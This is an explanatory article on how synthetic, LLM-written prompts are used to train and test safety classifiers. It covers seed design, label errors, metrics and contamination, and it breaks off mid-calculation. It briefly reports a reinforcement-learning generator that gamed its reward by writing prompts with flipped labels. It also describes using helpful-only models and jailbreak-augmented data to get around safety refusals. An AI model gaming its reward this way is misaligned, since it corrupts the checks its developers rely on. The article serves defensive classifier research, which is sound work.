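# Synthetic safety datasets from large language models: test design, contamination and what the scores mean

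## Safety classifiers and why their data is often synthetic

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail model, labels a piece of text as harmful or harmless, or assigns it to some other safety category. Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a safety classifier to check the user's prompt before the main model answers, the answer before the user receives it, or both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which compares current guardrail models, describes them as adding delay and cost to every request without adding a feature that users asked for.

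Most safety classifiers learn from examples, but developers often have few or no real ones, so they commonly have an LLM write them. A synthetic safety dataset is a collection of LLM-written prompts, each with a label. Developers use these datasets both to train classifiers and to test them, so it matters a good deal how closely the prompts resemble what people actually type.

For example, a company that runs a writing assistant might want a classifier to detect requests for scam messages. Its staff put together 200 short example prompts, called seed inputs. Half are harmful, such as a request for a text message that pretends to be from the recipient's bank, and half are harmless, such as a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. A language model, called the generator, then writes ten new prompts from each seed. This produces a dataset of 2,000 prompts, 1,000 labeled harmful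 and 1,000 labeled harmless. The ten prompts from one seed form a seed family. The dataset doesn't include the seeds themselves.

### Three kinds of classifier

The company could fine-tune an existing language model by continuing its training on labelled prompts until it outputs the right label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier of this kind, built on Qwen3.5 in sizes of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. It outputs a verdict and a policy category before the prompt reaches the main model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never receives the safety policy itself. It has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones, so flaws in the examples can end up in the policy it learns.

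A company can also write down its policy and send it, together with each user's prompt, to an LLM that returns a verdict. This is called a prompted classifier. It needs no examples from the company, and changing the policy only means editing a document. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this use. The model takes a policy and a text, then reasons its way to a label. This approach takes more time and computing power than a trained classifier and is often less accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *BARRED* (2026), which presents a method for training guardrails on custom policies, is motivated by the same shortcomings in models that accept any policy at run time. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried prompted classifiers first and then fine-tuned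 their own, partly because fine-tuning let them fix weaknesses systematically and partly because a specialised model can be cheaper to run.

The remaining option is an activation probe. As an LLM processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version as a baseline. For a prompt of n tokens it computes

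score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

A probe uses activations that the main model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with prompted and fine-tuned LLMs at spotting conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized LLMs of either kind, with roughly a millionth of the computation. However, Kramár and colleagues, who studied prompts about cyberattacks, found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

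Production systems combine different kinds of classifiers. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to an LLM. They needed the LLM for fewer than a tenth of the prompts and still missed fewer attacks than the LLM did alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and a second stage combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic at Anthropic. Probes may not remain weaker than LLMs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a probe that caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test sessions, compared with 72.7% for an LLM that read the text.

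Fine-tuned classifiers and probes need labelled examples for training. A prompted classifier doesn't, but testing how well it works still requires them.

### Splits and scores

Developers divide labelled data into three sets. They train the classifier on the training set, then use the development set, also called the validation set, to compare versions and pick the threshold. They leave the test set untouched until the end, because a developer who picks the best of twenty versions on one set of prompts is partly picking the one that happens to suit those prompts. Kramár and colleagues let no prompt appear in more than one set. They also used different kinds of prompt for development and testing, to avoid tuning the threshold to the kind they would report results on.

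The scam company might put 1,400 prompts into training, 200 into development and 400 into the test set. (With ten prompts to a seed, it matters a lot which ones go where.) Suppose the finished classifier does this on the 400:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 10 of 200, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 180 of 190, or 94.7%. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.92 here.

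All of these figures depend on the threshold. If the company lowers it, the classifier flags more prompts, both harmful and harmless, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate both rise. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

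The table only narrows the AUROC to between 0.855 and 0.995. There are 200 × 200 = 40,000 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one. In 180 × 190 = 34,200 pairs, the classifier flagged the harmful prompt and passed the harmless one, so it ranked them correctly. In 20 × 10 = 200 pairs, it did the reverse. In the other 5,600, both prompts fell on the same side of the threshold, so their order depends on scores that the table doesn't include. The AUROC is 0.855 if all of these pairs are ranked wrongly and 0.995 if all are ranked correctly.

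A classifier can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold a company would need. McKenzie and colleagues' main probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best LLM caught 55%. These detection rates are more relevant than AUROC for a company that blocks a prompt as soon as the classifier flags it.

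Accuracy, the share of all prompts labeled correctly, is misleading when one class dominates. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes guardrails built at JPMorgan for two of the bank's own LLM products. One was meant to catch prompt injection, meaning attempts to override a system's instructions. Its test set held 467 safe queries and 114 unsafe ones, so a model that called everything safe would have an accuracy of 80%. Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, also scored 80% before fine-tuning, while GPT-5.2 as a prompted classifier scored 78%. But GPT-5.2 had a much higher F1 averaged over the two classes, 0.73 compared with 0.45 for Gemma. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's accuracy to 95% and its averaged F1 to 0.92, both higher than GPT-5.2's.

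### Why developers generate their examples

Harmful prompts are a tiny part of ordinary traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe building OpenAI's moderation classifier. They found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. Finding 100 examples of self-harm at that rate would mean reading about 250,000 prompts. Rarity also lowers precision, the share of flags that are correct. If scam requests were as rare as self-harm prompts, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of other prompts would be right in fewer than one flag in a hundred.

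A classifier that only partly works can still help find more examples. Markov and colleagues had people label prompts to which their current model gave high or uncertain scores, and for rare categories this captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples. The method needs a first classifier, so for categories such as self-harm they had GPT-3 write the initial examples to train one.

Labels also cost money. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, cite a comparison from a task unrelated to safety, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Human labels for 3,000 sentences cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes, while GPT-3 produced the same number of examples in 46 minutes for $14.37. The paper also lists privacy as a reason to use synthetic data, since real prompts can contain personal details that a company may not want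 to copy into a training set. Sharma and colleagues collected their pool of harmless prompts from contractors rather than using production data.

A new policy has no past examples. For example, if a bank decides that its chatbot must never give financial advice, no public dataset of harmful prompts covers that rule. For their injection guardrail, Lakara and colleagues took 500 harmless queries from the product's logs and generated 500 unsafe ones. Sharma and colleagues keep their policy as a list of written rules, which they call a constitution, so that they can change the rules and generate new data when a new threat appears. However, *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) notes that an LLM told only to write "unsafe" examples tends to reproduce what it learned in training about what is unsafe, which may differ from the company's policy.

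Generated examples are mostly a substitute for real ones that a developer lacks. In the film-review comparison, a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples was 76% accurate, while one trained on half as many human-labelled sentences was 88% accurate. Nadăs and colleagues report that adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones raised scores by 3 to 26 percentage points on several tasks, but that the gain fell below 5 points once there were 1,000 real ones. Markov and colleagues already had a large set of good labels when they mixed in twice as many noisy generated examples, which made their classifier worse.

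### From 2022 to current practice

The approach dates from early 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one LLM write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to judge the replies. The classifier marked 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. When they trained the question-writer to elicit offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", an early example of a generator producing repetitive output. A month later, in *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used generated text to train classifiers. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. Fine-tuning existing hate-speech classifiers on these statements improved their results on three human-written datasets by 7 to 19%.

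Using LLMs to write safety data was well established by the end of 2024, at least for public datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on LLM safety. Of the 102 released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of LLM-written text, and very few of the 144 contained natural conversations with users. Most of the 144 were made to test chatbots, so the count is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

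The evidence for classifiers in 2025 and 2026 comes from individual projects, many of which use mostly generated text. The dataset behind *HaloGuard 1.0* has 1,259,451 records, generated from 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes using 74 open LLMs to write pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless but similar in appearance. Alfano and colleagues combined sessions from an automated attacker with data from vendors and from deployment, and had an LLM label all of it. Some projects still rely on older collections. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), less than a tenth of the 464,092 rows are synthetic.

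### Training on generated prompts and testing on them

Flawed prompts affect training and testing differently. Suppose that 100 of the company's 1,000 "harmful" prompts are harmless because the generator softened the request. In a training set, the other 900 still contain the harmful pattern, so the classifier may be only slightly worse. In a test set with the same share of wrong labels, a flawless classifier would classify the softened prompts as harmless, and its measured true positive rate would be 90%. A crude classifier that flags every mention of a bank might well score higher.

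Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image datasets they studied closely. But on one of these, ImageNet, a small model would have overtaken a larger one on the corrected labels if wrong labels had been 6% more prevalent.

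Generated prompts can also be too uniform. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that prompts an LLM writes freely tend to be clean and alike in style, which inflates apparent accuracy. If the company's generator opens most scam requests in the same way, the classifier may learn the opening and little about scams. A test on real requests would expose this, but a test on prompts from the same process (an in-distribution test) would miss it because most of the scam requests would share that opening.

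Lakara and colleagues used generated prompts only for training and development. They tested only on real queries with human labels, to avoid giving classifiers credit for learning the generator's quirks. McKenzie and colleagues likewise trained on text from GPT-4o and tested mostly on human-written text, although GPT-4o also labelled that text.

The scam company cannot copy this, since it has no real scam requests to test on. Other developers also test on generated prompts. For the test set in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), an LLM wrote Chinese and English prompts from the label definitions. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a precaution for such a test set. Its developers reserved 20 policy categories for testing before generation began, so that no policy description written for those categories could reach the training data.

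## How a model turns seed inputs into a dataset

A seed input is the material a developer gives the generator to start from when it writes new prompts. The company in the scam example starts from 200 example prompts. It could also start from a written policy, a list of attributes such as topic and tone, or short descriptions of situations in which someone might use its writing assistant. The generator fills in whatever the seed leaves open. Generators tend to produce similar prompts, so the choice of seed largely determines how varied the dataset can be.

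### Four kinds of seed

An example prompt constrains the generator more than other kinds of seed do, because the variations keep much of its topic, length, tone and wording. If a seed asks for a text message from a fake bank, its variations will mostly be about fake banks. The prompts stay close to something a person wrote, but a type of scam that no seed covers will probably be missing from the dataset. *SingGuard* (2026), a guardrail for text and images, reduces this risk by dividing its policy into narrow categories and expanding a small set of good seeds for each.

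A written policy defines what counts as harmful, but it doesn't specify who is asking, why, or in what words. If the company's policy forbids messages that trick the recipient into sending money or personal details, the generator has to come up with the tricks. It also has to interpret the rule, and short rules can be read in several ways. *AdaGuard* expands each category label into several descriptions of what the policy covers, some of which deliberately don't overlap, so that the classifier can be tested on descriptions it wasn't trained on.

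To use a grid of attributes, the developer lists possible values for each attribute and draws a combination for every prompt. The company might list eight types of scam, five channels and four tones, which makes 160 combinations. Ten prompts for each combination would give 200 prompts for every type of scam, though real users' requests won't be spread so evenly. *RePolicy* (2026) uses a grid to produce training data for a safeguard for AI agents, which are LLMs that act through software tools. It draws a set of tools and an environment, and an LLM writes the whole episode, from the user's request to the results of each action.

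In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi have an LLM derive the attributes from a policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. One of their policies requires a customer-service agent to send a set message when a user repeats themselves three times. One value the LLM proposed was a message in which one word changes to its opposite, which looks like a repeat but isn't one. The generator receives one value and a target label, and writes a borderline conversation to match. With more values, a larger share of their test cases was relevant to at least one value and the classifier became more accurate, though most of the gain came from the first few values.

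A described situation specifies who is involved and what is at stake, so the model only has to write what the person would type. For the scam company, one situation might be a landlord chasing late rent, and its harmful counterpart might be someone posing as a landlord to collect deposits. If an LLM also writes the situations, its habits shape both the situations and the messages.

| Seed | What it fixes | What the generator decides |
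|---|---|---|
| Example prompt | Topic, wording and style of one request | How far to depart from it |
| Written policy | The line between harmful and harmless | Who is asking, why and in what words |
| Grid of attributes | How often each listed value appears | How the values fit together, and anything not listed |
| Described situation | Who is involved and what is at stake | What the person would type |

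### From seed to finished prompt

The first step is to get the generator to write harmful prompts. Most commercial LLMs have had safety training, which makes them less likely to comply. In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) found safety-trained models such as Llama 3 less effective at writing malicious prompts and used an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, for much of the work. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of their own model, which Anthropic had trained to assist with any request. Terms of use can also be an obstacle. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* points out that many models' licences forbid using their output to train other models.

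Some developers use one model to write harmful prompts and another to write harmless ones. For *SingGuard*, the first model was trained to produce harmful content and the second was safety-trained. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) used much the same method. Using two models this way gets around refusals, but any difference in style between them then predicts the label.

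The second step is variation. Rad and colleagues gave their generator six kinds of change to choose from:

- replacing words with synonyms
- inserting stray words or characters
- adding grammatical mistakes
- making the prompt longer or shorter
- changing the tone
- adding irrelevant information

Other developers translate prompts or ask the generator to write as a particular kind of person. Mazza and Levi mention Persona Hub, a collection of a billion such personas.

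Varying a prompt can change its meaning as well as its wording. Translation may weaken the harmful intent of a request, so *SingGuard* rechecks every translated prompt against the policy. For their test prompts, Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model answer both the original question and the altered version, and dropped the altered version if the two answers had too little in common.

Next, the developer removes refusals. A generator that declines to write a scam request may return an apology, and without a filter that apology enters the dataset as a "harmful prompt". Sharma and colleagues used an LLM to filter out refusals. They report that even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or produce off-topic text, and that training on these outputs can make a classifier worse. A generator may also comply but write something harmless, which is harder to spot. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*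 warns that simple prompting often produces such harmless examples, and that training on them leads to over-refusal, where the system refuses legitimate requests.

Deduplication is simple for exact copies. For near-copies, developers usually turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

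The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Rad and colleagues rejected any rewritten prompt whose similarity to the original was above 0.85. They told the generator to make its rewrites differ, but this check doesn't compare rewrites of the same original, so two of them could still be nearly identical.

Finally, developers filter out prompts with doubtful labels and, if they can, prompts that don't resemble real use. Lakara and colleagues used one LLM to write prompts and another to tell them apart from real ones. Such checks need some real prompts for comparison, which the scam company doesn't have.

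### The high-stakes dataset

McKenzie and colleagues needed examples of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations to train their probes. They first asked GPT-4o for these directly, but the results relied too much on particular words to convey the stakes. A probe could have learned those words instead, so they had GPT-4o first generate a situation and then write what someone would say about it.

The first part used a grid with three attributes, which were a topic, the role of the people involved, and an "impact factor", meaning what makes the stakes high or low. One combination had the environment as the topic, teachers and students as the people, and permanent harm as the impact factor. GPT-4o wrote two situations for it. In the high-stakes one, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea. In the low-stakes one, students are losing interest in the school's compost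 project. GPT-4o had instructions to write situations of similar length.

In the second part, GPT-4o received both situations and wrote one text for each. The two texts had to share the same tone, language, style and approximate length, and be as similar as the situations allowed. In the example above, both had to be questions in English from someone who sounds vulnerable. The high-stakes text was a plea for help gathering evidence against the plant, and the low-stakes text came from an anxious teacher who wanted to revive the students' enthusiasm.

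The pairing is the most useful idea in this design. If high-stakes texts were mostly anxious and low-stakes texts mostly casual, a probe could learn to detect anxiety instead of stakes. Each tone, language, style and length appears in both high-stakes and low-stakes texts, so none of them helps much in predicting the label. Pairing doesn't balance vocabulary, because texts about a polluted sea and a compost heap use different words. McKenzie and colleagues therefore removed texts dominated by a few words that hinted at the label. They also removed texts whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

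The finished dataset has 8,000 texts, and generating it took about three hours. Its make-up is as follows:

| Attribute | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| Language | English 4,862; Hindi 1,078; German 1,052; French 1,008 |
| Tone | Casual 2,295; overly polite 2,033; vulnerable 1,851; angry 1,821 |
| Length | About 20 words 2,940; 50 words 2,359; 100 words 1,664; 200 words 1,037 |
| Style | Third person 1,924; a character's perspective 1,680; response to the situation 1,501; question 1,518; prompt to an LLM 1,377 |

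Only 36% of the texts are questions or prompts to an LLM. The rest are statements, such as an angry remark about safety at a building site. The mix makes it harder for a probe to rely on the form of a text, but a company that wants to classify requests to a chatbot would probably want a higher share of them to be requests.

A long list of topics is also weak evidence of broad coverage. The grid has 44 topics, 14 roles and 17 impact factors, which make 10,472 combinations, more than the number of texts, so some combinations are missing. Some topics overlap, such as "Journalism" and "Journalism and Media", and the number of texts per topic ranges from 98 on legal compliance to 418 on science and space exploration.

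The generated dataset was still useful when some real examples were available. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe trained on 256 examples of the kind of text it would be used on did better when the generated dataset was added to its training data.

### Starting from a constitution

Sharma and colleagues began with written rules. For a classifier that blocks requests related to chemical weapons, they wrote one list of harmful categories and a longer list of harmless ones. The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as cooking and common medicines, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing scams, which this classifier is supposed to let through.

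The helpful-only model wrote queries for the categories, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to train a second classifier that checks the main model's output. Sharma and colleagues removed refusals, then expanded the data by translating it, paraphrasing it and changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). They also applied jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training) and combined several of these changes in one prompt.

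The held-out test set contained 5,681 jailbreak attempts, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons and using techniques absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points. These results are good evidence that generated data can train a useful classifier. They are weaker evidence about how it would handle new questions, since every attempt pursued the same ten.

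In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues left out the prompts generated from the harmless list but kept a separate pool of harmless prompts. Including the generated prompts improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, probably because the classifier learns from them where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies. It then gives harmless prompts lower scores, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch more harmful prompts without blocking more harmless ones. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless categories also hurt performance, while more training data and more kinds of alteration generally helped.

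Generating more data didn't always help. For an earlier classifier, Sharma and colleagues had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They left this data out of the chemical-weapons classifier because the supposedly harmless examples that came with it were too similar to the harmful categories.

The classifiers also made many more mistakes on difficult chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, and larger classifiers did make fewer such errors. The seeds may have contributed too, because most of the harmless chemistry on the list is everyday or school-level and did little to steer the generator toward harmless expert-level questions. In their work on the successor system, Cunningham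 and colleagues suggest improving the training data with examples that better represent real traffic and generated examples aimed at the intended boundary.

### Paraphrasing and adversarial training

Ilin and colleagues, at Apple, started from example prompts. Experts drew up a list of risks, and human testers wrote prompts for each, including borderline cases. One of their examples concerns self-harm themes in requests to a music service. An LLM expanded each risk into related concepts, placed the concepts in realistic requests, and varied the style. They also took seeds from two public datasets, ToxicChat and WildGuard. From these seeds they produced a million prompts, half safe and half unsafe. A fifth were paraphrases and the rest freer variations.

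They then trained a small classifier, with 300 million parameters, on different amounts of this data. These are its F1 scores on four public test sets:

| Training data | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| With 100,000 generated prompts | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| With 200,000 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
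| With 500,000 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| With 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 prompts produced the largest gain, and adding more reversed part of it. On WildGuard, training on anything less than the full million prompts made the classifier worse. The classifier improved steadily only on HarmBench, which contains no safe prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 there, so the improvement might only mean that the classifier had become more likely to flag prompts of any kind.

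Selecting prompts carefully helped more than generating a larger number of them. Ilin and colleagues compared the embeddings of prompts generated from ToxicChat with those of a small set of real ToxicChat examples, and kept only prompts with a similarity of at least 0.60. Training on this smaller set raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. This suggests that many of the million prompts were too far from real use to help. However, the filter selects for resemblance to ToxicChat, so a gain on ToxicChat doesn't show that the classifier would improve elsewhere.

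Ilin and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the generator learns to write prompts that are hard for the classifier to label. They measured the classifier's loss on each training example, which is high when the classifier's score is far from the label. They discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss as probable errors and kept those with above-average loss from the rest. They then fine-tuned a generator on these examples, used it to write 10,000 new prompts, and trained the classifier on those prompts.

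F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.04 on three of the test sets but fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat, the main target for improvement. On ToxicChat, the area under the precision-recall curve, which like AUROC covers all thresholds, rose from 0.74 to 0.78. Apparently the classifier had become better at ranking prompts, but its threshold no longer suited the new scores. Choosing a new threshold on a development set might have reversed the drop in F1.

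A further version used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for prompts on which the classifier had a high loss. The generator soon learned to write an unsafe prompt when asked for a safe one, and vice versa, so the label was wrong and a classifier that judged the prompt correctly had a high loss. After two rounds, the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat had fallen to 0.47 and its area under the precision-recall curve to 0.69, both worse than before any adversarial training. Rewarding difficulty therefore only works with a separate check that the labels are still correct.

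### Writing new text from real text

Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, wanted a classifier that detects health advice in LLM output. Most public examples of health advice come from people, and LLMs write differently, so the researchers used a method called back-querying. Starting from an existing text, they asked Llama 3.1 8B what question a user might have asked to get it. They then gave that question back to the model and kept its answer, which was a text on a related subject in the style of an LLM. The same method could also produce prompts.

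The intermediate question is the weak point, because it may keep little of the original text. A passage about an acne treatment led to the question "What is the best diet for me?", and the new text was about diets. Cheng and colleagues generated texts from two datasets of health advice. Only 18% of the new texts from the first dataset still contained health advice, and 54% of those from the second, so the original labels could not be used for the new texts. Instead, they grouped similar texts into clusters, had a person label one text from each cluster, and applied that label to the rest.

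They trained a classifier in two stages, first on a mix of public and generated texts and then on generated texts alone. On HeAL, a public test set of 402 texts, its accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4o as a prompted classifier, a difference of 14 texts. Comparing their own classifiers is more useful for judging the generated data. Accuracy was 80.6% for one trained without generated texts and 77.6% for one trained only on them. On this test, generated texts improved accuracy when added to the other training texts but lowered it when used alone.

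Cheng and colleagues also tested on 5,000 real samples from their company's systems, and the classifiers ranked differently. The one that had completed only the first stage did best, with a false positive rate of 0.7%, compared with 2.9% for the two-stage version and 3.9% for the one without generated text. Only eight of the samples contained health advice, so the test provides a lot of information about false alarms but almost none about missed cases. The best accuracy on this test, 99.2%, is lower than the 99.8% a classifier would get by never flagging anything.

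### Attempts to control coverage

In all these designs the developer chooses seeds and hopes that the generated prompts will spread out. Rad and colleagues, at Capital One, tried to steer where they end up. They took 600 prompts for each of four categories of harm from BeaverTails and WildGuard, two public datasets. They turned each prompt into a vector by adding up the embeddings of its tokens, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to accept such a vector as part of its input. The training loss had two parts:

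loss = (error in predicting the text) + α × (distance from the target vector)

The distance gives most weight to the output tokens closest to the target, and α, set to 3, controls how much the distance counts. The model takes a vector and a category name and writes a new prompt that should lie near the original. The vector doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the original exactly, so the new prompt differs from it. This stage added another 600 prompts per category.

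The method controls where new prompts fall relative to the existing ones, but it doesn't find regions that the existing prompts miss, because every target vector comes from one of them. If the scam company used it, the new prompts would lie near its 200 seeds, and any kind of scam that its staff hadn't thought of would still be missing. A nearby vector also doesn't guarantee the right label. A request to copy a paid online course, from the illegal activities category, became a journalist's question about whether they could use a copyrighted image without permission.

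In the second stage, a generator rewrote the prompts using the six kinds of change described earlier. Each rewrite had to differ enough from its original, belong to the same category according to an LLM, and show at least one of the requested changes. If a rewrite failed, the LLM explained why and the generator tried again, up to five times. Rad and colleagues added 1,200 of these prompts per category, 2,400 in total.

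They trained two small language models, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, to assign prompts to the categories and tested them on the datasets' own test sets. The scores are F1, averaged over categories:

| Classifier and test set | Original prompts | With first stage | With both stages | Both stages, unchecked rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
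| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

We can't tell from the first three columns whether better coverage or more data changed the scores, because the training set doubles from one column to the next. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because their training sets are the same size, and there the checks add between 0.01 and 0.05. In three of the four rows, doubling the data with unchecked rewrites did not improve on the first stage's score, and in one of those three it lowered it.

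## Labels and the traces a generator leaves

A generated prompt usually comes with a label. If the developer told the generator to write a harmful prompt, the dataset lists the result as harmful. This is an assigned label, which records what the developer asked for. A judged label comes from a person or, more often, an LLM that reads the finished prompt and decides whether it is harmful.

For example, one of the scam company's harmful seeds asks for a fake text message from the recipient's bank. If the generator softens this into a request for a bank's warning to its customers about fake texts, the assigned label is still "harmful", but a judge would call the request harmless. The generator might also turn the harmless seed about an unpaid invoice into a request for a payment reminder to companies that never ordered anything, which is invoice fraud but would still be labeled "harmless".

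Sometimes the assigned label is true of the scenario behind a prompt but useless for training. For example, a generator given a description of someone posing as a landlord to collect deposits might write a request for a friendly message asking a new tenant to send the deposit today. "Harmful" fits the scenario, but nothing in the request reveals the fraud, so a judge who reads only the request would label it harmless. "Harmless" is the better training label because the classifier receives the same text and would otherwise learn to flag requests from ordinary landlords.

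### Dropping the doubtful cases

McKenzie and colleagues used both kinds of label. GPT-4o wrote each text from a high-stakes or low-stakes situation, which gave the text an assigned label. It then read the text and scored the stakes from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in that score. For this step, the researchers didn't define "high-stakes" and told GPT-4o to rely on its prior knowledge. Scores of 1 to 3 meant low stakes and 8 to 10 meant high stakes. The researchers dropped texts that scored 4 to 7 or had low confidence.

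One of the dropped texts is a remark that honesty must prevail and that disclosing an error protects the speaker's integrity. It came from a high-stakes situation, but nothing in the text shows how serious the error was, so either label would be a guess. Leaving it out of the training set is reasonable.

McKenzie and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to their test data, where it can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. Suppose that 80 of the scam company's 400 test prompts are borderline, and that the classifier gets 95% of the clear prompts right but only 65% of the borderline ones. Its accuracy on all 400 is 89%. Dropping the borderline prompts raises the score to 95%, although the classifier hasn't changed and users will still send borderline requests. The company could instead keep those prompts in a separate test set and report how often the classifier flags them.

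The filter can have a cost in training too. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, sort examples by how a classifier behaves while it learns them. If p_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label at training step t, then over T steps

confidence = (1/T) Σ p_t

variability = standard deviation of p_t

Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, while hard ones have low confidence and low variability. Ambiguous examples have high variability because the classifier's predictions for them keep changing during training. They tend to lie near the boundary between the classes, so they may be especially useful for learning where that boundary is. An example can be ambiguous for the classifier but clear to GPT-4o, so a filter based on GPT-4o's scores doesn't remove all the ambiguous examples, though it probably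 removes some.

Besides using a model's stated confidence, researchers can find doubtful labels by having the model label the same text several times. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had an LLM label each text five times, kept labels that came up in at least four runs, and put the remaining texts into special categories for ambiguous cases. This keeps the hard cases available for a separate test, but a wrong label can still be kept if the model repeats the same mistake across runs.

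Another option is to have a panel of LLMs check the labels. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 946 of 12,726 generated labels were wrong. The panel caught 95.2% of the wrong labels, and 98.0% of the labels it flagged were wrong. By these figures, removing the flagged items would cut the error rate from 7.4% to about 0.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers accepted any label the panel agreed with and so could not count mistakes that the panel shared with the original labeller.

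Models can also agree because they all fall back on the same default label. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of LLM labels for Bengali social media posts, calls this an "agreement illusion". If several judges label every unclear prompt "harmless", their agreement is not evidence that those prompts are harmless.

### Checking the judge against people

To check GPT-4o's labels, McKenzie and colleagues scored 20 texts from each of their six evaluation datasets by hand, with two annotators for each text. They then converted all scores to "high" or "low". The annotators agreed with each other on 77.6% of texts and with GPT-4o on 86.7%.

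It may seem odd that people would agree more with a model than with each other, but simple arithmetic can produce this result. Suppose GPT-4o was always right and each annotator independently made a mistake on 13.3% of texts. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which would happen on

0.867² + 0.133² = 0.77

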